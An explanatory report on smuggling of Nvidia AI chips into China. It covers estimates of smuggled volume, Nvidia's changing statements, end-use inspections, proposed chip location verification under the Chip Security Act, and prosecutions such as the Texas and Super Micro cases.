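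Wu and Olcott also reported that a server with eight B200s cost up to $489,000 in China, about 50% more than in the United States. That left smugglers and middlemen roughly $160,000 per server to divide. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 B200s. Epoch AI assumes that only about half the chips were B200s and estimates a total of about 24,000 chips.

Legal sales may reduce smuggling. In the same reporting, several distributors said black-market sales fell noticeably after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, even though the H20 is much weaker than the B200. The effect may not have lasted, because Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

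CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers modeled the two methods described above, shell companies and cloud companies, and gave each unknown (such as the number of front companies or the size of an order) a range based on reported cases. They then ran the model many times with random values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

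As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Traders can easily advertise chips that they don't have or that other traders are also advertising.

Epoch AI published a more elaborate estimate in April 2026. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, counting an H200 as one and a B200 as about 2.5. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

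Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways. It first added up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the probable number of black-market sellers in China by the probable sales of each, which gave a median of about 700,000.

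The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and the public cases account for 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 160,000. If they account for 25%, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the total is 520,000, and at 10% it is 1.3 million. Epoch AI based the 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely similar to chip smuggling.

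Two unresolved cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. If Nvidia really did count every Megaspeed chip, that total falls by more than a third. Epoch AI treated the cases as separate, but the December indictment connects them, so some servers may be counted twice.

The newsletter ChinaTalk made a third estimate, which Epoch AI set beside its own and the CNAS figures:

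| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | takes the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method for its count of Chinese sellers, so an error in CNAS's assumptions could have affected all three.

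Trade statistics offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have reason to lie to Malaysian customs but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because the import is legal in China. At the prices above, the $3.2 billion gap would buy very roughly 50,000 to 80,000 B200s. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips.

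Two later claims point to higher totals. According to Grunewald, The Information reported this autumn that Alice Huang had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips into China, citing two people who know her. That is about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, though it is unclear how many of the 240,000 were Megaspeed's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 December, uses the firm's own data to put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is about a million chips if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

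Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and its low and high estimates imply shares of roughly a fifth and more than half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total, about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing rented from Western companies. Epoch AI's median would be about a quarter of either total.

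CNAS estimated a much smaller share for 2024. In its median estimates, smuggled chips provided 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training models and 6% of what it acquired for running them. China could still buy H20s legally at the time, and few Blackwells were available to smuggle. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

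If the controls aim to limit China's total computing power, a leak of a quarter to a third is a serious failure. But Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled computing power is only about 3% of the global stock, roughly what one American AI company, xAI, had at the time.

The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, and the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates stop at the end of 2025, before Peters testified. They provide a baseline for judging his promise, but they don't show whether smuggling has risen or fallen since. Epoch AI suggests that recent prosecutions may have reduced smuggling.

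### The DeepSeek report

Huizenga had raised with Peters Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), which relied on one unnamed senior Trump administration official. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy criticised American export controls in general terms.

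Huizenga told the hearing that, according to Reuters, DeepSeek had used "illegally smuggled" chips. Reuters had written more cautiously that the training could represent a violation. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, somebody had almost certainly broken the law, because Washington had approved no Blackwell sales to China. Renting them in Malaysia would probably have been legal at the time. The official described the Inner Mongolia location only as likely.

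The claim is also difficult to test from outside. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips from the model, so a model without such traces would fit both the accusation and a denial. The Information had reported two months earlier that DeepSeek used dismantled Blackwell servers, which makes the claim more plausible. But both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the sources may overlap.

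### How Nvidia's position changed

Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that Nvidia had seen no evidence of smuggling, and the Financial Times noted in July that the company had "long insisted" on this. Nvidia also argued that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because only authorised buyers receive service and support. There is some truth in this, since Wu and Olcott found that the largest Chinese technology companies mostly did not put smuggled chips in their own data centres. The buyers were smaller firms and independent data-centre operators, some of which sold computing power to others.

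When The Information described the dismantled servers in December 2025, Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it pursued any tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. By then Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia.

Huang abandoned the general denial on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China. He was under unusual pressure, having admitted in November to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He told the senators he had never given her confidential information.

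Huang did not make the same admission about Megaspeed. When Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he answered, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But he also told Senator Mike Rounds that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company after inspections, because "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". It is hard to see how Nvidia could have counted every chip if Megaspeed was keeping some boxes closed, unless the later warehouse visits included those boxes.

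Huang's main defence, in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia was creating new compliance posts and using tracking software.

In 2024, Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to a report by The Information that Fortune cited. In 2025, the Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia knew about or took part in the sales the newspaper had uncovered.

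Nvidia's direct customer is often a server maker, so Huang's statement could be true even if hundreds of thousands of chips reached China through the server makers' customers. Under the EAR, a seller can be liable if it knew diversion was highly probable, even if it did not believe diversion had occurred. According to NPR, Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025.

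What Nvidia's staff saw during those months matters because an investigation alone does not make diversion highly probable, and companies sometimes continue to supply a customer under investigation. Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department in November to find out what they saw, and in particular whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). After prosecutors unsealed the Megaspeed charges in December, Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government.

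## Checking where chips end up

Once a chip has left the United States, BIS cannot see where it goes. The agency relies on what the seller knows about the buyer, tips, customs records and visits by officials. Congress is considering whether to add a signal from the chip itself.

### Sellers and whistleblowers

The exporter makes the first check. It looks at the buyer's name and ownership and for warning signs, such as a company with no history in computing. Nvidia has a global team for this work, and Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December that he had created two senior posts to lead it, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. Nvidia's board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls.

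Screening happens before the chips move, so it can show that an order makes no sense but not that chips were diverted. It also usually covers only the next company in the chain. Megaspeed would have passed many ordinary checks because it rented real data centres and had real customers. The seller also loses money whenever its screening stops a sale.

Insiders can supply evidence of what the seller knew, which lists of names don't contain. A salesperson who saw messages about a fake customer can turn an unexplained gap in the paperwork into a criminal case. But tips arrive unpredictably, and some come from rivals or dismissed employees with reasons to exaggerate, so investigators still have to find supporting documents.

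BIS accepts tips, but ECRA does not provide for rewards. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting fine. A penalty the size of Applied Materials' $252 million would yield a reward of between $25 million and $76 million, but a whistleblower who reported a shell company with no money would receive nothing. The scheme would therefore appeal mainly to people inside server makers and large resellers, who are also the most likely to notice a customer ordering more servers than it could run.

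### Customs records

Investigators can search customs records for patterns that nobody has reported. One example is the $3.2 billion gap, described above, between Chinese and Malaysian figures for server trade. The gap suggests which border to watch but doesn't identify any offenders.

Records of individual shipments name a sender and a receiver. C4ADS used them to find 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth only about 0.4% of the gap. The two studies cover slightly different countries and years, but the difference in scale suggests that most smugglers do not describe their cargo honestly enough for a search to find it. Customs codes are also broad, so a declaration for "servers" may cover machines with eight Blackwell chips or none. The records often become available months after the goods have moved on.

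### An end-use check from selection to refusal

BIS makes some end-use checks before deciding on a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and are still there. Both kinds of check follow much the same process.

Analysts first choose whom to visit, using licence applications and the declarations that exporters file when goods leave the country. They prioritise cases involving sensitive goods, unfamiliar buyers or places known for diversion. The November 2026 rule should give them more applications to choose from.

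The officer then needs permission, because an American official has no legal power to enter a building in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. The check depends on the company's agreement and the host government's tolerance. In China, the Ministry of Commerce schedules the visits and its officials attend them, so the company knows in advance that the officer is coming.

At the site, the officer compares what is there with what the exporter declared, including the company's identity, the number of servers, their serial numbers and the work they are doing. A large AI data centre has many servers to count. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, and an officer who spent one minute on each would need about 35 working days.

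Checking a random sample is much faster than checking every chip. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed initially failed to locate about 37% of the chips. If an officer had checked ten chips chosen at random from the full list of serial numbers, the chance of finding all ten in place would have been about 1% (0.63^10). If only 1% of the chips were missing, a sample of ten would miss the problem about 90% of the time, and the officer would need to check around 300 for a 95% chance of detecting it. The officer would also need a complete list of serial numbers, and quick access to every site so that the company couldn't move servers between buildings ahead of the inspection.

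If everything matches, BIS can grant the licence or close the file. If the goods are missing, it can refuse further licences, open an investigation or propose the company for the Entity List. If the officer cannot establish that the company is genuine, BIS can put it on the Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company, and must get a signed statement from it even for goods that need no licence.

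Under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS begins moving a company onto the Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and onto the Entity List after another 60 days without a check. The policy punishes companies for their government's conduct, which is harsh on honest ones, but it gives them a reason to lobby their officials. It seems to have had some effect in China, since BIS removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List in December 2022 after completing checks on them.

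Peters told the House subcommittee in February that he had seen no evidence of long delays to checks in China and that a year's delay would be unreasonable. Under the 2022 policy, BIS should start the process of adding a company to the Entity List after about a third of that time. IANS reported no figures for requests or completed visits, so Peters may have seen no long delays because BIS requested few checks.

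If each of the 11 export control officers Kamlager-Dove cited completed one visit every working day, or about 230 a year, together they would make roughly 2,500 visits. That is equivalent to 8% of the 30,500 licence applications BIS processed in 2025. The real pace must be slower, because each officer covers several countries and every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to chemicals. But BIS also sends agents from the United States on short trips and asks commercial staff at embassies to make visits, so more than 11 people can do checks.

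Even a well-run check only shows where chips are on the day of the visit. Smugglers reportedly dismantled Blackwell servers after an inspection. A second, unannounced visit might have caught them, but officers can rarely make one when they need a government's consent.

On 19 August 2025 Trump signed the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which requires BIS to report to Congress each year on licence requests and end-use checks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, each entry must include details such as the applicant, the recipient, the value of the goods and whether BIS approved the request. The first report was due by 19 August 2026, if Congress provided the money.

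The law covers only organisations that are located in an arms-embargoed country and appear on either the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. It does not cover checks on a Malaysian data centre or on an unlisted company in Shanghai. BIS can publish the aggregate licensing statistics, but Congress would learn little about chips that disappear in Southeast Asia even from a complete report.

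### Timing a chip's answer

A chip could help to show where it is by responding quickly to a message from a "landmark", a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a request containing a random number, and signs the request so that the chip can verify it. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key stored inside it and sends it back. The landmark then checks the chip's signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

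The time puts an upper limit on the distance, since no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre a signal moves at about two thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres away.

If a signal makes the round trip in 10 milliseconds, it has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that range includes all of peninsular Malaysia but not Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A response from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds.

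A slow answer does not prove that a chip is far away. An answer that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested connection and a roundabout cable route. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method is therefore good at confirming that chips are where they should be, but someone has to investigate the chips it cannot confirm.

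The calculation also assumes ordinary fibre. Radio links and some newer cables carry signals at close to the full speed of light, so a cautious inspector would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. For a landmark in Singapore, that still rules out Shenzhen, but the faster speed matters closer to the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China. To rule out China, a landmark there would need an answer in less than 1.4 milliseconds, even over ordinary fibre, and the chip needs some of that time to compute its signature.

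A smuggler could try to cheat by having a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. Relaying the message to the chip would fail, because the trip to China and back would delay the reply. The cheat would work if the smuggler extracted the chip's secret key and copied it to the Malaysian computer, so the system's security depends on how well the chip protects its key.

A bigger practical difficulty is that some chips cannot respond to a location check. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and a chip in a warehouse has no power. Nvidia maintains that the 50,000 Megaspeed chips it first failed to find were in storage. They would not have responded from there, and they probably would not have responded if someone had taken them to China and disconnected them. A location check also does not show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents servers in Malaysia,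 the chips will respond from Malaysia, where they are supposed to be.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers can install to monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. It could also indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

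By December 2026 Nvidia was more forthcoming. Huang told the Senate that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling." He did not say how many chips it covered or give an example of a diversion it had caught. Customers choose whether to install the software. It is useful to an honest cloud company that wants to know whether a landlord has moved its servers, but a smuggler will not install it unless Nvidia makes it a condition of sale or support.

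### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to check that advanced chips have not gone to China or another forbidden destination. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The amended Chip Security Act, often called a chip-tracking bill in press coverage, defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic audits at the buyer's site, a company's formal statement that its chips are all accounted for, or a location check of the kind described above. It also allows other methods, and does not necessarily require a chip to report anything. The blogger Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department chooses among the methods.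 The department could accept audits and statements to spare Nvidia trouble, or insist on response-time checks for tighter control.

Rehman's main complaint about the audits is that they are "periodic", since a company that can predict an inspection can bring servers back for the day. Nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for this reason. Reports of smugglers waiting for an inspection to pass support the complaint. The text does not require random audits, though it does not prevent Commerce from ordering them.

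Huizenga, one of the bill's supporters, drafted another version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, kept the same menu of mechanisms but loosened several obligations. The committee's text required mechanisms that work "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text required them only so far as they are consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would write. The deadlines, all counted from the day the Act becomes law unless the table gives another starting point, changed as follows:

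| Requirement | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's redraft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion to BIS | 180 days | One year | One year, but the reporting duty is optional |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

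The optional reporting duty may matter more than the delays. When a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, the exporter or operator finds out first. If that company doesn't have to tell BIS, the government may know no more than it does now.

Under the redraft, a formal statement vouching for chips must come from an American-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit a large American cloud company with its own data centres in Malaysia. Sales by a reseller that hands over the servers and never sees them again would probably need an audit or an electronic check instead.

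Huizenga's text also includes reassurances for the industry. It would not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" that could disable a chip, or any location check that needs a physical change to the hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

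The redraft would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Licensed sales have made it harder to tell whether an H200 found in Shenzhen was smuggled, and the record could solve that problem by letting investigators check whether the chip was supposed to be there. The record was also optional in the committee's text, but Rehman argues that it should be compulsory. The argument is persuasive, because if the record had large gaps, investigators couldn't tell whether a missing entry meant smuggling or poor record-keeping.

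The Chip Security Act would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The office also expected the Act to expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties. Although this was a budget estimate rather than a study of smuggling, it does not suggest that the Act would lead to many new cases. The estimate leaves out most of the expense to companies that already need licences, because budget rules do not count new licence conditions as mandates.

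### Whether the mechanisms would work, and whether buyers would accept them

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip industry's trade group, opposed the bill three weeks before the committee vote. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips.

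Nvidia belongs to the association, but a cosponsor of the bill says the company took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had discussed the technical details with him and reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reported. He said they had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

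Both accounts could be true. Foster is an interested party recalling a conversation, but his account is plausible because the basic exchange of signed messages uses well-understood techniques. No deployment has yet shown whether it works reliably for millions of chips, on poor connections and against owners who want to deceive it. The association's statement applies much less to audits and company statements, which have been in use for years and require nothing on the chip.

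Other critics worry about how foreign customers would react. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but argues that a government mandate would suggest that Washington was taking control of the technology. The Chinese government has already used this fear. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

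Some of the concern is technical, because any function that lets an outsider query a chip adds software that an attacker might exploit, and a record of where thousands of chips are would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Designers can keep the risk fairly low with a response-time check, which needs only a short exchange of messages and no power to switch anything off. Foster, however, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with verification before the chip could connect. Foreign buyers would then have good reason to worry that Washington might withdraw its approval.

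Some companies oppose the Act, but six wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support it, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales. The sponsors had made a similar case in the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which suggested that verified chips could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. Easier exports are probably the best answer to the worry about trust. A data centre in Malaysia that now needs a licence for every order might well accept a location check if it got its chips sooner.

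The Act would do little about chips that have already gone missing. Its requirements apply when someone exports a chip or moves it to a new user or country, so chips already installed abroad would be exempt until then. A smuggler who moved one would break the new rule as well as the old ones, but without a mechanism BIS might not find out.

### The 2027 defence bill

The Act's supporters want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, because Congress almost always passes that bill. In July they moved to include the Act and two other measures aimed at China. The Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales, and the MATCH Act concerns chip-making equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described this as a new escalation in the technological rivalry.

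The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason. Their opposition had little to do with chips, but it meant that a measure with unanimous support in committee depended on a bill that had almost failed.

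The chip measures gained support after the November revelations about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. His support mattered because his committee oversees export controls.

Five days later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, released a new text of more than 4,000 pages, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026). It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They do not name the Chip Security Act, but the requirements they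 describe match its purpose. They also do not say whether the negotiators kept the committee's version, Huizenga's looser one or something else, so it is unclear from their article whether companies must report a missing chip to BIS.

Shepardson and Freifeld report that the new text includes the MATCH Act, which former White House official Chris McGuire said had been softened. The tracking provisions could have been softened too. McGuire also said the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

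As of 8 December, the House had not voted on the new text, though it could do so that week. The Senate would also have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it. If he signed it on 31 December with the deadlines from Huizenga's redraft, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by 29 July 2027, and exporters would not need a working mechanism until the end of that year.

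## Bringing criminal cases against smugglers

Exporting a chip without a required licence is a crime if the exporter acts wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the export is illegal. The exporter need not know which regulation the export breaks. To win a conviction, prosecutors must prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt, which is not required for a civil fine. BIS agents can investigate and make arrests, but only the Justice Department can prosecute.

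Between 2020 and 2024, two subsidiaries of the German manufacturer Bosch exported about $72.4 million worth of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without the required licences. Bosch's compliance staff had wrongly concluded that the relevant rule did not cover software, and they failed to act on warnings from other companies. Bosch reported itself and called the mistakes unintentional. In June 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, though Bosch had to give up $11.4 million and pay BIS a civil penalty. The department made that decision under a policy that rewards self-reporting, so the decision doesn't settle whether ignoring the warnings was wilful.

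### Charges and maximum sentences

ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. Prosecutors usually add other charges. Smuggling goods out of the country carries up to 10 years. Exporters must file an electronic declaration of what they are sending, to whom and where, and knowingly filing a false one is a separate crime. Moving the payments can be money laundering. To prove conspiracy, prosecutors have to show that there was an agreement to break the law, but not that any chips reached China.

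Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reported that the defendants in the Florida case faced up to 200 years in prison for a scheme worth about $3.89 million. Such totals add together the maximum sentence for every count. Judges usually let sentences for the same scheme run at the same time, so the totals are a poor guide to how long anyone will spend in prison.

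Many defendants don't face ECRA's 20-year maximum. In the Texas case that Peters cited, only one of the three individual defendants did, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The other two faced a maximum of ten years because prosecutors relied on smuggling charges. The $1 million limit on fines isn't firm either. The department said the Texas company could be fined up to twice its gross gain from the offence.

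### Forfeiture

After a conviction, a court can also order a smuggler to forfeit the proceeds of the crime, property used to commit it and the smuggled goods. This can cost the smuggler far more than the fine. At the prices the Financial Times reported in 2025, a smuggler who sold 100 eight-chip B200 servers in China would have taken in up to $48.9 million, including a markup of about $16 million over the American price. A $1 million fine would take about 6% of that markup. Forfeiture could take all the proceeds, about three times the markup, if the government could find the money.

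Smuggling proceeds are hard to find when the buyer's bank is in China and the smuggler has already spent most of the payment on more servers. Agents therefore try to seize chips and cash early, before a court decides who may keep them. The U.S. Department of Justice said that agents in the Texas operation had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Criminal forfeitures made up more than $81 million of the $278 million that Peters reported for fiscal year 2025, a total that covers all types of exports.

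### From a lead to a sentence

The Texas investigation grew from one buyer to a network. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, used his company, Hao Global, to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wire China. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the shipping papers misdescribed the goods, sometimes as "adapter modules". Prosecutors say more than $50 million came from China by wire transfer to help pay for the scheme.

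The BIS field office in Dallas investigated with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the immigration agency's investigative arm. BIS can determine whether an export needed a licence, the FBI handles counterintelligence, and HSI has powers at the border. Federal prosecutors in Houston worked with lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. The court kept the documents sealed until December, by which time agents had arrested two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. The Texas case had already produced two convictions, one of them against a company, so it was further along than Peters's reference to "indictments and arrests" suggested.

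Wilfulness is usually the hardest thing to prove. The best evidence is often what the defendants wrote or did to hide the destination, because an exporter who believed the shipments were legal would have little reason to hide it. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers removed Nvidia labels in American warehouses and replaced them with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. They also allege that Yuan agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China and discussed a cover story to get detained equipment released.

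Phones can provide even more useful evidence. In an earlier California case, agents who searched the company ALX Solutions seized the phones of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang. The U.S. Department of Justice said the phones contained messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade American law. A warning not to mention China can be more damaging in court than a text that mentions it. In the case against Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English, Zheng allegedly told Kelly to keep China out of their texts because it might attract the government's attention, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown*.

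Agents can arrest a suspect once a judge approves a criminal complaint, which is a sworn statement of the evidence. To take a serious federal charge to trial, prosecutors normally need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears only the government's side. Neither document is proof of guilt. The Wire China reported that Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and chosen a jury trial.

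Trump's decision to allow H200 sales threatened the Houston trial. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House material about the policy, and had indicated he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the material was privileged. On 15 June, Hoyt withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

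The January 2026 policy does not legalize exports made in 2024 or 2025. But a defence lawyer can ask jurors why the government calls a chip a grave danger to national security while approving its sale to the same country. The question may not be a legal defence, but prosecutors would rather not answer it in front of a jury.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, less than a month after Peters testified, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Each was charged with conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

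Prosecutors allege a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in Southeast Asia. According to Dennis, the company bought that amount and forwarded $510 million worth to China. News reports mostly use the larger number, but the smaller one better reflects how much prosecutors can trace into China.

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that many of the machines on display were non-working dummies and that the real ones had gone to China. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

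If this account is right, an inspector could have checked every serial number on the list and found nothing wrong. The inspector might have discovered the problem by switching on some of the servers, but not by counting more of them. The account is also a good argument for the signed location checks that Congress is considering, because a secret key inside a chip is much harder to move than a sticker.

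Sun first pleaded not guilty, but on 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, with two bank accounts frozen, and the court will not sentence him until September 2027. The delay gives prosecutors time to use him as a witness against Liaw first. It also gives Sun a strong reason to help them, which Liaw's lawyers will no doubt point out to the jury.

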